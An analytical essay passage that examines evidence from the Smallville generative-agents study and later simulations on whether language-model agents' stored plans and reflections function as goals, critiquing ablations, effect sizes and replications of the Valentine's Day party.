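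Φ(3.01 / √(2 × 4.17² + 0.7² + 0.7²)) = Φ(0.50) ≈ 0.69

A judge would prefer the full system's answers to those of the version without reflections about 69% of the time. The last column of the table gives the corresponding figure for every source.

| Source of the answers | What it could draw on | Rating | How often the full system would beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Observations, plans, reflections | 29.89 | – |
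| No reflection | Observations, plans | 26.88 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | Observations | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | A replay of the agent's life | 22.95 | 88% |
| No memory | Nothing in the memory stream | 21.21 | 93% |

The full system was clearly the best, but just over half of its 8.68-point advantage over the version without memory came from remembering what had happened. Access to observations added 4.43 points, access to plans 1.24 and access to reflections 3.01. Judges would prefer the version with observations and plans to the version with observations alone only about 58% of the time.

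These shares partly depend on the order in which Park and colleagues removed the parts. They always removed reflections before plans and never tested a version with observations and reflections but no plans, so the 1.24 points measure what plans add for an agent without reflections. Plans might add less for an agent that has reflections, because a reflection that Klaus is dedicated to his research already suggests where he will be in the afternoon. They might also add more, if the model uses the two together.

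Park and colleagues say they didn't intend the crowdworker baseline to represent the best that human experts could do, so the crowdworkers' low rating doesn't mean that the agents were more humanlike than people. A screenwriter who had spent a week studying Klaus's file would probably have done better than a crowdworker who had watched a replay for a small fee.

### How certain and how large the differences are

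Park and colleagues first used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which estimates how often chance would produce ranks this different if the judges had no preferences. The result was H(4) = 150.29, p < 0.001. They then compared the sources in pairs with Dunn's test, and every pair differed significantly (p < 0.001) except the crowdworkers and the version without memory.

The Kruskal–Wallis test is for independent groups, but each judge here ranked all five sources. The result is so large that this hardly affects the overall conclusion that the sources differed.

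The comparison that isolates plans is more puzzling. The paper reports its gap of 1.24 points as highly significant, but not the larger gap of 1.74 points between the crowdworkers and the version without memory. The tests use ranks rather than ratings, so significance needn't match the size of the rating gap exactly. But a split of 58 to 42 among 100 judges would be weak evidence, because 100 tosses of a fair coin give a result at least that uneven about 13% of the time. For reflections, a split of 69 to 31 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

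The paper doesn't report how many judges preferred each version. The TrueSkill ratings allow only an estimate, and the real split over plans may have been more lopsided. Still, the published numbers are much stronger evidence that reflections improved the answers than that plans did.

Park and colleagues also report an effect size of 8.16 for the difference between the full system and the version without memory, which they describe as eight standard deviations. This makes the difference sound far larger than it was.

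An effect size normally compares the difference between two averages with how much individuals vary. Suppose that men in some country are on average 13 cm taller than women, and that heights within each sex have a standard deviation of 7 cm. The effect size is 13/7, or slightly less than 2. Suppose a researcher measures 10,000 people of each sex, so that she knows each average height to within about 0.07 cm. If she divided 13 by 0.07, she would get an "effect size" of 186. That number would reflect how sure she is that men are taller on average, and it would grow if she measured more people, even if the difference in height stayed the same.

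The figure of 8.16 has the same problem. Getting it from a gap of 8.68 points requires dividing by 1.06. That is close to the combined uncertainty of the two ratings, about 1.0, and much smaller than the spread in performance, 4.17. The exact calculation is unclear, since dividing by the uncertainty of a single rating would give about 12.

Dividing by the default spread in performance instead gives an effect size of about 2.1, which is still large and corresponds to the 93% in the table. If the two versions really differed by eight standard deviations of performance, a judge would prefer the version without memory in fewer than one in a hundred million comparisons, rather than about seven in a hundred.

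### Maria's birthday present for Wolfgang

Maria Lopez's answer to one question best illustrates what reflections added. The researchers asked what she might get Wolfgang Schulz for his birthday. Without access to reflections, she said she didn't know what he liked, although she had talked to him many times. With access, she said he was interested in mathematical music composition and suggested books on the subject or special software.

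Both answers drew on the same two days in Smallville. Maria's file contained her conversations with Wolfgang in both cases, but only the reflections summed up what they revealed about him. Without reflections, the model could still have worked out his interests during the interview if the program had retrieved the right conversations. Reflection drew these conclusions in advance and stored them in a sentence that the program could easily find.

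So a reflection can change what an agent proposes to do. Choosing a present to suit someone's interests is also simple means-end reasoning, so this example is more relevant to goals than an agent's ability to state its age. It is also a good example for the view that stored sentences work as beliefs, because a sentence about Wolfgang's interests affected the agent's proposal as a belief about them would affect a person's.

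However, the interviewer supplied the aim of buying Wolfgang a present, and the reflection only helped Maria's agent find a way to achieve it, so this isn't a good example of an agent forming its own goal. Nothing in the paper suggests that she had thought about his birthday before or bought anything afterwards. The researchers also picked this single answer to show how reflection helps, so we can't tell from it how often reflection made this much difference.

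### The reduced systems never ran the town

The researchers removed plans and reflections only for the interviews. Every agent had run with the full system for the two days before, and all the answers drew on memories from those days.

This matters most for plans, because the researchers hid them only after they had shaped the agents' behaviour. With Klaus's plans hidden, his file still contained observations of him working in the library and having lunch at Hobbs Cafe, which he had done because the program was carrying out those plans. If an interviewer then asked what he would be doing at 6 pm, the model could make a reasonable guess from his habits.

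Park and colleagues did not re-run the town for each version because the simulations would have diverged, making the answers hard to compare. In a new run, Maria might never have met Wolfgang, and then her answer about his birthday would not have been evidence about the effect of reflection.

"Generative Agents" also argues that the differences it found are probably underestimates, because the reduced systems would not really have followed the same path through the two days. A Klaus without plans would have eaten lunch repeatedly, so he would have had stranger memories to talk about as well as worse access to them. This is plausible, especially for plans, but not guaranteed. A town without reflections would also have had no mistaken reflections, which in the full system can influence everything the model writes later.

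The argument is about believable answers and doesn't apply to the party. Isabella's agent didn't obviously need reflections to hold it. Her seed already contained the party, Maria's contained the crush on Klaus, and the paper doesn't mention any reflection that contributed to the invitations or the decorating.

Removing plans might even have brought more guests. For the four agents who were interested but had no plan to go, the invitation may never have reached the prompt for the day's outline. Without outlines, the program would have to prompt the model at 5 pm for what each agent should do now. If that prompt included the invitation, the model could have sent the agent to the cafe. But Isabella might also have forgotten to decorate, or guests might have wandered off after ten minutes, and nobody knows which effect would have been larger.

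In the Stanford HAI article, Joon Sung Park compares what happened in the town to a domino effect and says that believable individuals should also behave like humans as a group. That may be true, but the ablation doesn't test it, because it evaluated individuals one at a time.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, warn against this step. They find that work on simulated societies often treats evidence that the individual agents function well as evidence for claims about the group. They argue that such a simulation needs agents that can remember facts, but that this doesn't show what produces the group's behaviour. They are mainly concerned with simulations that claim to explain real societies, but the same gap in the evidence exists for the narrower question of what produced a party in Smallville.

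They also give an example of better evidence. In it, researchers who suspect that a recommendation algorithm makes the users of a simulated platform more polarised weaken the algorithm, run the simulation and measure whether polarisation falls. Park and colleagues also removed parts of their system, but they measured interview answers rather than the size of the party.

### What the judges could reward

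Even for individual agents, the ablation measured how convincing their answers were rather than whether they pursued goals. A judge chose the answer that sounded most like the agent, and could check it against the memory stream. If the stored plan had Klaus studying at 10 pm and his answer agreed with it, the answer would look convincing whether or not he had studied. Access to plans could therefore raise a version's rating just by helping the model repeat them.

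The questions also gave the agents little chance to show that they were pursuing goals. All five planning questions were about what the agent would be doing, or would have just finished doing, at a certain time of day. None were about what the agent was trying to achieve or what it would do if its plan failed. The party came up in a memory question, "Was there a Valentine's day party?", which an agent could answer even if it had stayed at home.

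In one question about reactions, the researchers asked Klaus what he would do if he saw a friend in the street. He greeted the friend but apologised that he was on his way to the library and didn't have much time. A plan should affect a person this way, by limiting what else he is willing to do. But the question was hypothetical, and the paper doesn't report how Klaus answered it when the researchers hid his plans. Each judge also saw only one question about reactions and one about plans, and the paper gives a single rating for all five categories together, so we can't tell whether access to plans helped with the questions where it should have mattered most.

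The crowdworkers show especially clearly that being believable is different from having goals. They were people with plenty of goals, yet the judges ranked them fourth out of five. The crowdworker who answered for Klaus was playing a part and did not intend to write a paper on gentrification. A better performance would have earned her a higher rating without giving her Klaus's aims. The study compared five portrayals of the same person, and the crowdworker's was certainly only a portrayal. Someone who thinks the agents only portray goals can accept all of the study's results.

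The ablation is still relevant to the dispute because it shows that the stored sentences affect what the model writes, at least in interviews. Someone who thinks that these sentences are beliefs and desires needs them to have such effects. The results are evidence of these effects for observations and reflections in particular, but they don't show whether the effects extend to what the agents do over an afternoon.

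Researchers in this field commonly rely on impressions of believability. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on simulations of this type and found that 22 used subjective judgments as their only primary method of validation. That may be enough for a video game, because players mostly care whether the characters seem alive.

### Running the town again

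Testing whether the party depended on plans or reflections would require running the town with both, with only plans, with only reflections, and with neither, then counting the guests each time. All four versions would keep the observations and the seeds, including Isabella's intent to hold the party. In the versions without plans, the program would prompt the model at every step for the agent's next action.

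The main score would be attendance, measured as the number of agents who had heard about the party and were at Hobbs Cafe between 5 and 7 pm on 14 February. Since some of them might be there for coffee, the researchers should subtract the number who were there at the same time the day before. They should also record how many agents heard about the party, because low attendance could mean that few agents heard about it or that many who did stayed away.

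A single run of each version would not be enough. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeat every condition of their own simulations 30 times and treat each run, not each agent, as one data point. Analysis of the party should also treat each run as one data point, because the guests influence one another.

Thirty runs would probably be enough to detect even a small effect. In the three ordinary runs by Choi and colleagues, attendance differed by at most two guests. If attendance generally varies by about this much, 30 runs per version could detect an average difference of one guest. Three runs are too few to estimate the variation reliably, so it would be wise to check it after the first ten.

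The comparison would also need to control for the wording of the prompts. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues had two agents play ten rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or defect. They described the agents' strategic character either in prose or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. The change in format lowered the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points with one recent model, gpt-5.2, but changed it by only about one point with another, deepseek-v3.2.

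Removing the agents' plans would change the length and layout of many prompts, so attendance could drop for reasons unrelated to planning. To rule this out, the researchers could add a version in which each agent gets a schedule in the usual format but from a different day. If the guests came when they had their real plans but not when they had the wrong ones, the content of the plans would be responsible. Repeating the comparison with a second model would also be sensible, because models differ so much.

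The four main versions would require 120 runs, which at 2023 prices would have been too expensive for most university groups. A cheaper design would avoid re-running the first day. The researchers could save the state of the full town on the night of 13 February and start many short runs from that copy, some with planning switched on for the 14th and some without. In the runs without planning, they would also have to hide the plans already in the files.

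This design would address Park and colleagues' worry about comparing towns that have developed differently, because every run would start with the same friendships, decorations and invitations and would last less than a day. The design couldn't show whether Isabella needed plans to invite people in the first place. But if about as many guests came without plans as with them, the invitations in their files must have been enough to bring them to the cafe.

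## Whether later systems reproduce the result

Choi and colleagues branched a re-run of Smallville at midnight on 13 February in much this way, but to study the fear of disease rather than planning. They ran the first day three times, with all 25 agents on a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. After each run, they simulated Valentine's Day twice, once with agents who had read a newspaper article about a swine flu epidemic before going to bed and once with agents who had read nothing.

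### The party on a newer model

The versions without the article come closest to repeating the original experiment. The table shows how many agents knew about the party and how many were at Hobbs Cafe between 5 and 7 pm, not counting Isabella.

| Run | Knew, no article | Came, no article | Knew, flu article | Came, flu article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
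| 3 | 13 | 8 | 11 | 1 |

The original party result replicated. The news reached almost exactly as many agents as in 2023, and about 60% of the agents who knew about the party came, compared with 42% of the invitees in the original run.

This may be due to changes in the program rather than the newer model. In the original program, an invitation could easily be missing from the prompt for the next day's outline. Choi and colleagues' prompt includes a plan note for that day and instructs the model to give the exact time and place of anything scheduled. They also had the model reason in writing before almost every answer, and they fixed a fault that had sent agents to default places such as the park when the model's output was unusable. These changes could help agents miss fewer parties without making them any more committed to going.

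Five agents came in all three ordinary runs: Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam. If the guests had been a random selection of Isabella's 24 neighbours each time, the expected number of agents at all three parties would be

24 × 8/24 × 6/24 × 8/24 ≈ 0.7

Even if the same 12 agents had heard about the party in every run and the guests were drawn at random from them, the expected number would be only about 2.7. Something that stayed the same between runs, such as the seeds or the agents' routines, must have made these five likely to come. Knowing the host doesn't fully explain this, since Ayesha, Klaus and Sam had no relationship with Isabella at the start.

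Klaus is the one guest whose seed in the original run gave him no known reason to attend, yet he came every time. But he was also in the cafe in the second flu run, when there was no party. He may have liked being there in the early evening, although guests in the ordinary runs stayed for 80 minutes on average, which is a long time for a coffee visit.

### When Isabella called it off

The flu article tests the planted aim against a serious obstacle, which the original run never did. In the first run, 13 agents knew about the party with or without the article, but eight came without the article and only Carmen Ortiz came when it was included. Since the same number knew about the party, the article must have changed what they did with the invitation.

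Isabella held the party in that run but postponed it in the other two. In the third run, the model's plan for her day included telling her regular customers about the postponement in person, and at about half past two she told Eddy. No human had written that step, which is a sensible means to a new end because guests who hadn't heard would turn up.

Sam turned up without having heard that the party was off, and Isabella had to tell him when he arrived. This is good evidence for dispositionalists, because his trip would have got him to the party if it had still been on.

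Choi and colleagues also ran one version with an article about type 2 diabetes, which isn't infectious. Seven guests came, and Isabella planned to use the party to raise awareness of diabetes. So the agents gave up the party only when the danger was one that a party would increase, which is how Bratman's planners should behave.

However, the flu prompt steered the model quite strongly toward keeping the character at home. It contained an instruction to explain how the news might affect the character's social interactions, and a statement that the article reminded the character of a few neighbours who had seemed unwell lately. A reader given the same text would also expect the character to stay at home. The simulation ended that night, so it is unknown whether Isabella would have set a new date, as someone who still wanted a party would.

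### The same numbers from two formulas

Smallville's best-known result, that 13 agents knew about the party and five came, is fairly easy to reproduce without simulating a whole town. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes a much simpler simulation. The researchers prompted a DeepSeek model to decide whether to invite an acquaintance and whether to attend, then fitted a formula to each set of answers. One formula gives the probability of inviting an acquaintance, which rises with the closeness of the relationship, and the other gives the probability of attending.

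They then applied these formulas to a network of 25 points for two simulated days. When each point had about six acquaintances, on average the news reached 11.4 points and 4.5 attended. When every informed point could pass the news to every other point, it reached all 25.

The match depends partly on the assumed number of acquaintances. In Smallville, the average agent had about four at the start and 18 at the end, so six is a reasonable choice but not the only one. Still, the points in this network have no daily plans or reflections, and each one records only whether it has been told. Anyone who cites the 13 and the five as evidence of goals would have to explain why a network of weighted coin tosses produces similar numbers.

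Isabella postponing the party and telling her customers is better evidence, because neither formula covers it.

### Planted events in other towns

Other researchers have kept the Smallville design but planted different events. In *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested eight events, including a philosophy lecture, a fitness competition and a cocktail workshop. Each involved three to six agents running on GPT-4o. In the basic version, the researchers told every participant about the event. In the hard version, they told only the host, who had to invite the others, as Isabella did. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, scored the results from 1 to 10.

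| What the model scored | Everyone told | Only the host told |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilling one's role | 7.04 | 3.21 |
| Being in the right place | 8.69 | 4.50 |
| Carrying relevant items | 6.71 | 5.14 |
| Consistency with daily requirements | 7.87 | 8.07 |
| Quality of interaction | 6.91 | 4.50 |
| Average | 7.44 | 5.08 |

The agents were good at carrying out an event they already knew about, but much worse at making one happen through invitations. Tian and colleagues attribute this to failures in both inviting and taking part. Their agents also had a harder task than those in Smallville, because they had to walk at a limited speed and collect the items they needed before each action. Their events also needed a larger share of the guests to attend, since a party can go ahead with five guests out of twelve but a dinner for four may fail if two don't come.

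*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, reports an even clearer failure. Isabella's assigned goal is to host a coffee tasting at her cafe at 3 pm on 14 February. In one run she invited nobody, another agent spread the wrong details, and the cafe stayed empty.

The researchers then trained the model on 57,239 comparisons. Eight software engineers had produced these over four weeks by going through simulations of other events and, at individual steps, choosing the best of three outputs or writing their own. In the run after training, Isabella invited people, other agents passed the news on, and most of the participants came. Gao and colleagues offer this pair of runs only as an illustration, but they found a similar change across ten events held out of training. With one model, the share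 of time agents spent coordinating events rose from 8% to 36%, and the share they spent taking part rose from 2% to 13%.

The failed tasting fits the view that a sentence in an agent's file can be a desire, but only if it guides the agent's planning. The untrained Isabella's file explicitly stated a goal, but she did nothing about it.

The tasting's success makes it harder to say whose goal it was. The engineers had instructions to prefer outputs that advanced the agent's stated goal, so the training made the model readier to act on whatever goal its prompt contained. Filling the cafe took both the goal in Isabella's file and a model ready to pursue it, which is a reason to credit the goal to the language agent as a whole.

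Most of these studies lack a run without the planted event. *GOD* (2026), which describes a control room for simulated societies, includes one. Its researchers placed 22 agents on a university campus and compared a run without any event to 14 runs with events such as a public lecture, a power cut or a rumour that something had been cancelled. But they interviewed the agents only two steps after the event, which is long enough to check what an agent believes but too short to see whether it has taken up a project.

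### Removing parts and running the system again

Park and colleagues hid plans and reflections only during interviews. Other researchers have removed a part and rerun the whole system, which gives better evidence of what the part does. Of these studies, *PAVE* (2026) has the setting closest to Smallville. It reports five runs of a small town for each version of its agents, all on GPT-4o. But the part removed was a gate in a system for deciding when agents may legitimately break a rule, and Smallville has no equivalent.

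The best evidence on planning comes from *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated economy in which agents have to eat, study, produce goods and trade them at prices that change with every purchase. The planner splits an agent's long-term objective into parallel branches, such as personal development and trading, and splits each branch into smaller tasks. Before an agent acts, the program checks whether the planned actions are possible and repairs the plan if they aren't.

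Fan and colleagues ran 80 agents with each version of the planner. On a complex task with several objectives, splitting up the objective raised the agents' gain in education by 14.51 points, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.77. If every agent in one group is compared with every agent in the other, Cliff's delta is the share of comparisons the first group wins minus the share it loses. Without ties, 0.77 means that agents whose planner split up the objective gained more in about 88% of comparisons and less in 12%.

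This is stronger evidence that plans are useful than Smallville's 1.24 rating points, because it concerns what agents achieved rather than how their answers sounded. It is weak evidence about where their goals came from, since an agent can achieve the same results with a goal it was given as with one from its own reflection. An objective in this system can come from the initial setup, a human user or the agent's reflection, and the program stores all three kinds in long-term memory.

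Studies of reflection have given less consistent results. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AEL*, had an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 manage a portfolio of ten stocks. They scored it by the Sharpe ratio, roughly the average return divided by how much returns fluctuate. The full system reached 2.13, 27% higher than the best version with memory but no reflection, implying a ratio of about 1.68 for that version.

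In this system, reflection means working out why results got worse. After a loss in a falling market, for example, the model concluded that memories from rising markets were misleading the agent. It later proposed a new retrieval method that accounted for market conditions, and the average reward rose from 0.19 to 0.38. Xu and colleagues found that reflection helps when different conditions call for different memories, but not when one retrieval method is always best.

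In an engineering study, however, reflection made no difference. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 set up and run fluid-flow simulations in specialist software from written requests. It solved 106 of 110 cases (96.4%). When they added an instruction to reflect on the files before running the software, it again solved 106.

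The word "reflection" covers rather different activities here.

| System | What the model does when it reflects | How it can find out that it was wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Infers general statements about a character | No check | More believable interview answers |
| AEL | Explains why investments did worse | Later returns | 27% higher Sharpe ratio |
| Fluid simulations | Checks its files before running them | Error messages from the software | None |

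None of these tasks required the agent to form a final goal, because the researchers had already decided that it should earn a good return or produce a correct simulation. A satnav that gets better at rerouting after a wrong turn will reach more destinations, but the driver still chooses them. Such experiments can show how well an agent finds means to a given end.

### Whether newer models need separate steps

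Shi and Zhang suggest that their reflection instruction added nothing because current models already reread and correct their work without being told to. This is plausible, but the model failed only four cases without the instruction, so their test left little room for improvement.

Error messages helped much more. When the model could use the software only twice per case, which is about the minimum for a simulation, it solved 71.8% of the cases. With up to ten uses, it solved 96.4%. Smallville's agents get no such messages. If the model wrongly infers that Klaus is dedicated to his research, nothing in the town will show that the inference is wrong. A result from a setting with constant feedback may not apply to reflection about a person's character.

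Newer models can also take in far more text, which removes one of the original reasons for writing reflections. Choi and colleagues gave the model up to 1,000 raw memories for each interview question instead of a short summary, and found that its answers were much more accurate. With that many records, Maria's agent might not have needed a stored reflection to choose Wolfgang's birthday present. But Choi and colleagues kept both planning and reflection in their town, so they didn't test whether the simulation would work without them.

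It isn't clear that a newer model makes the agents much better at keeping appointments. Gao and colleagues ran the same architecture on several models and had two of them, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v3.2, score the results from 1 to 5. The last column covers runs in which people steered some of the agents.

| What the models scored | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | With human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right place | 2.39 | 2.68 | 3.12 |
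| Right time | 2.94 | 2.97 | 3.07 |
| Fulfilling one's role | 2.81 | 3.05 | 3.25 |
| Consistency with requirements | 3.07 | 3.09 | 3.41 |
| Quality of interaction | 2.30 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

GPT-5.2 was much better at conversation than GPT-4o, but hardly any better at acting at the right time. The scores are somewhat suspect because GPT-5.2 was scoring its own agents, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can be biased. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* had already found that many simulations relied on subjective judgments alone, and replacing a human judge with a model doesn't make the judgment more objective. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by counting guests.

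In the same study, the engineers disagreed with the model most about how important each memory record was. Of three ratings, they picked the model's top choice only 29% of the time, slightly less often than by chance. Yet correcting the importance ratings alone barely improved the agents' behaviour. Retrieving better memories doesn't help much if the model then makes a poor plan from them.

An agent still needs some text to keep an aim from one day to the next, but that text needn't come from a scheduled planning step. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a description of its character, tools for communicating, and a memory that the model writes to when it chooses. An unprompted note about something the character means to do is a better sign that the agent has taken up an aim than a plan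 that the program calls for every morning.

### Towns without a planted aim

In these systems, planted aims often spread and agents often act on them, though both can fail when the host has to invite the others. None of the systems described so far shows an agent adopting and keeping an aim that nobody planted. Alisch and colleagues' town comes closest to a fair test of this, because they gave its 50 agents no task.

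The agents could post publicly, send private messages, set up group chats or do nothing. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 70 hours each. They point out that most findings about such societies come from a single run, citing Smallville and Project Sid, a 2024 simulation by the company Altera, among their examples. Across their own ten runs, 32 of 37 measurements were stable.

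In every run, the agents contacted many others in the first hours, then dropped most of them and settled into a few lasting pairs. Alisch and colleagues count a pair as lasting once it has been in contact for seven hours in a row. Pairs that appeared in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as one would expect from how sociable each agent was. This result held for the main combination of model and characters but not for the others the researchers tried.

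No one scripted these friendships, and they lasted. But constant messaging is weaker evidence of wanting to talk here than it would be between people. A new message also triggers the program to give its recipient a turn, so a model that replies politely to every message could keep a conversation going for hours. Alisch and colleagues mention in passing that agents may drop contacts who don't fit their "self-formed goal or persona", but they measured who talked to whom, not what the agents were trying to do.

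They also ran a version of the experiment in which someone edits Isabella's file overnight, giving agents another agent's memories but leaving their character descriptions alone. On a set of personality tests, this moved an agent's scores about 60% of the way towards those of the agent whose memories it had received. When they swapped the memories and conversations of two agents and restarted the world, each behaved like the other from its next turn. The model was the same throughout, so the stored text caused the change. However, all the personality comparisons involved the same strongly authoritarian character, and a milder one might have had less influence.

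Changes in what an agent says about itself are still weak evidence of a new aim. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, made eight copies of one agent and gave them short briefs that differed only in which values they stressed. The copies then discussed a public budget for 30 rounds. They filled in a personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets before and after the discussion. Their answers shifted by about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies given the same briefs but no discussion.

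The researchers also had some agents write alone for the same number of rounds, and this produced about three quarters of the shift. The remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the result doesn't establish that the agents influenced each other. Similarly, two days of accumulated text might have changed how Isabella described her interests, even if her neighbours' suggestions about literature had no particular effect.

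Zheng and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, count each run as one observation. By that standard, Choi and colleagues compared six observations, three towns with the flu article and three without. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. Chance alone would therefore separate the groups this completely one time in ten, although a drop from eight guests to one is hard to attribute to chance.

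The ten worlds of Alisch and colleagues would be a good place to look for goals that nobody gave the agents. Researchers could search the agents' notes for unassigned projects, such as starting a reading group, and check whether the agents were still working on them two days later. They could also cut the private channel between two agents who have stayed in contact. If the agents only reply to incoming messages, their contact should end. If one of them looks for the other in the public feed or sets up a group chat to continue the conversation, their friendship would be much harder to explain as a habit of replying.
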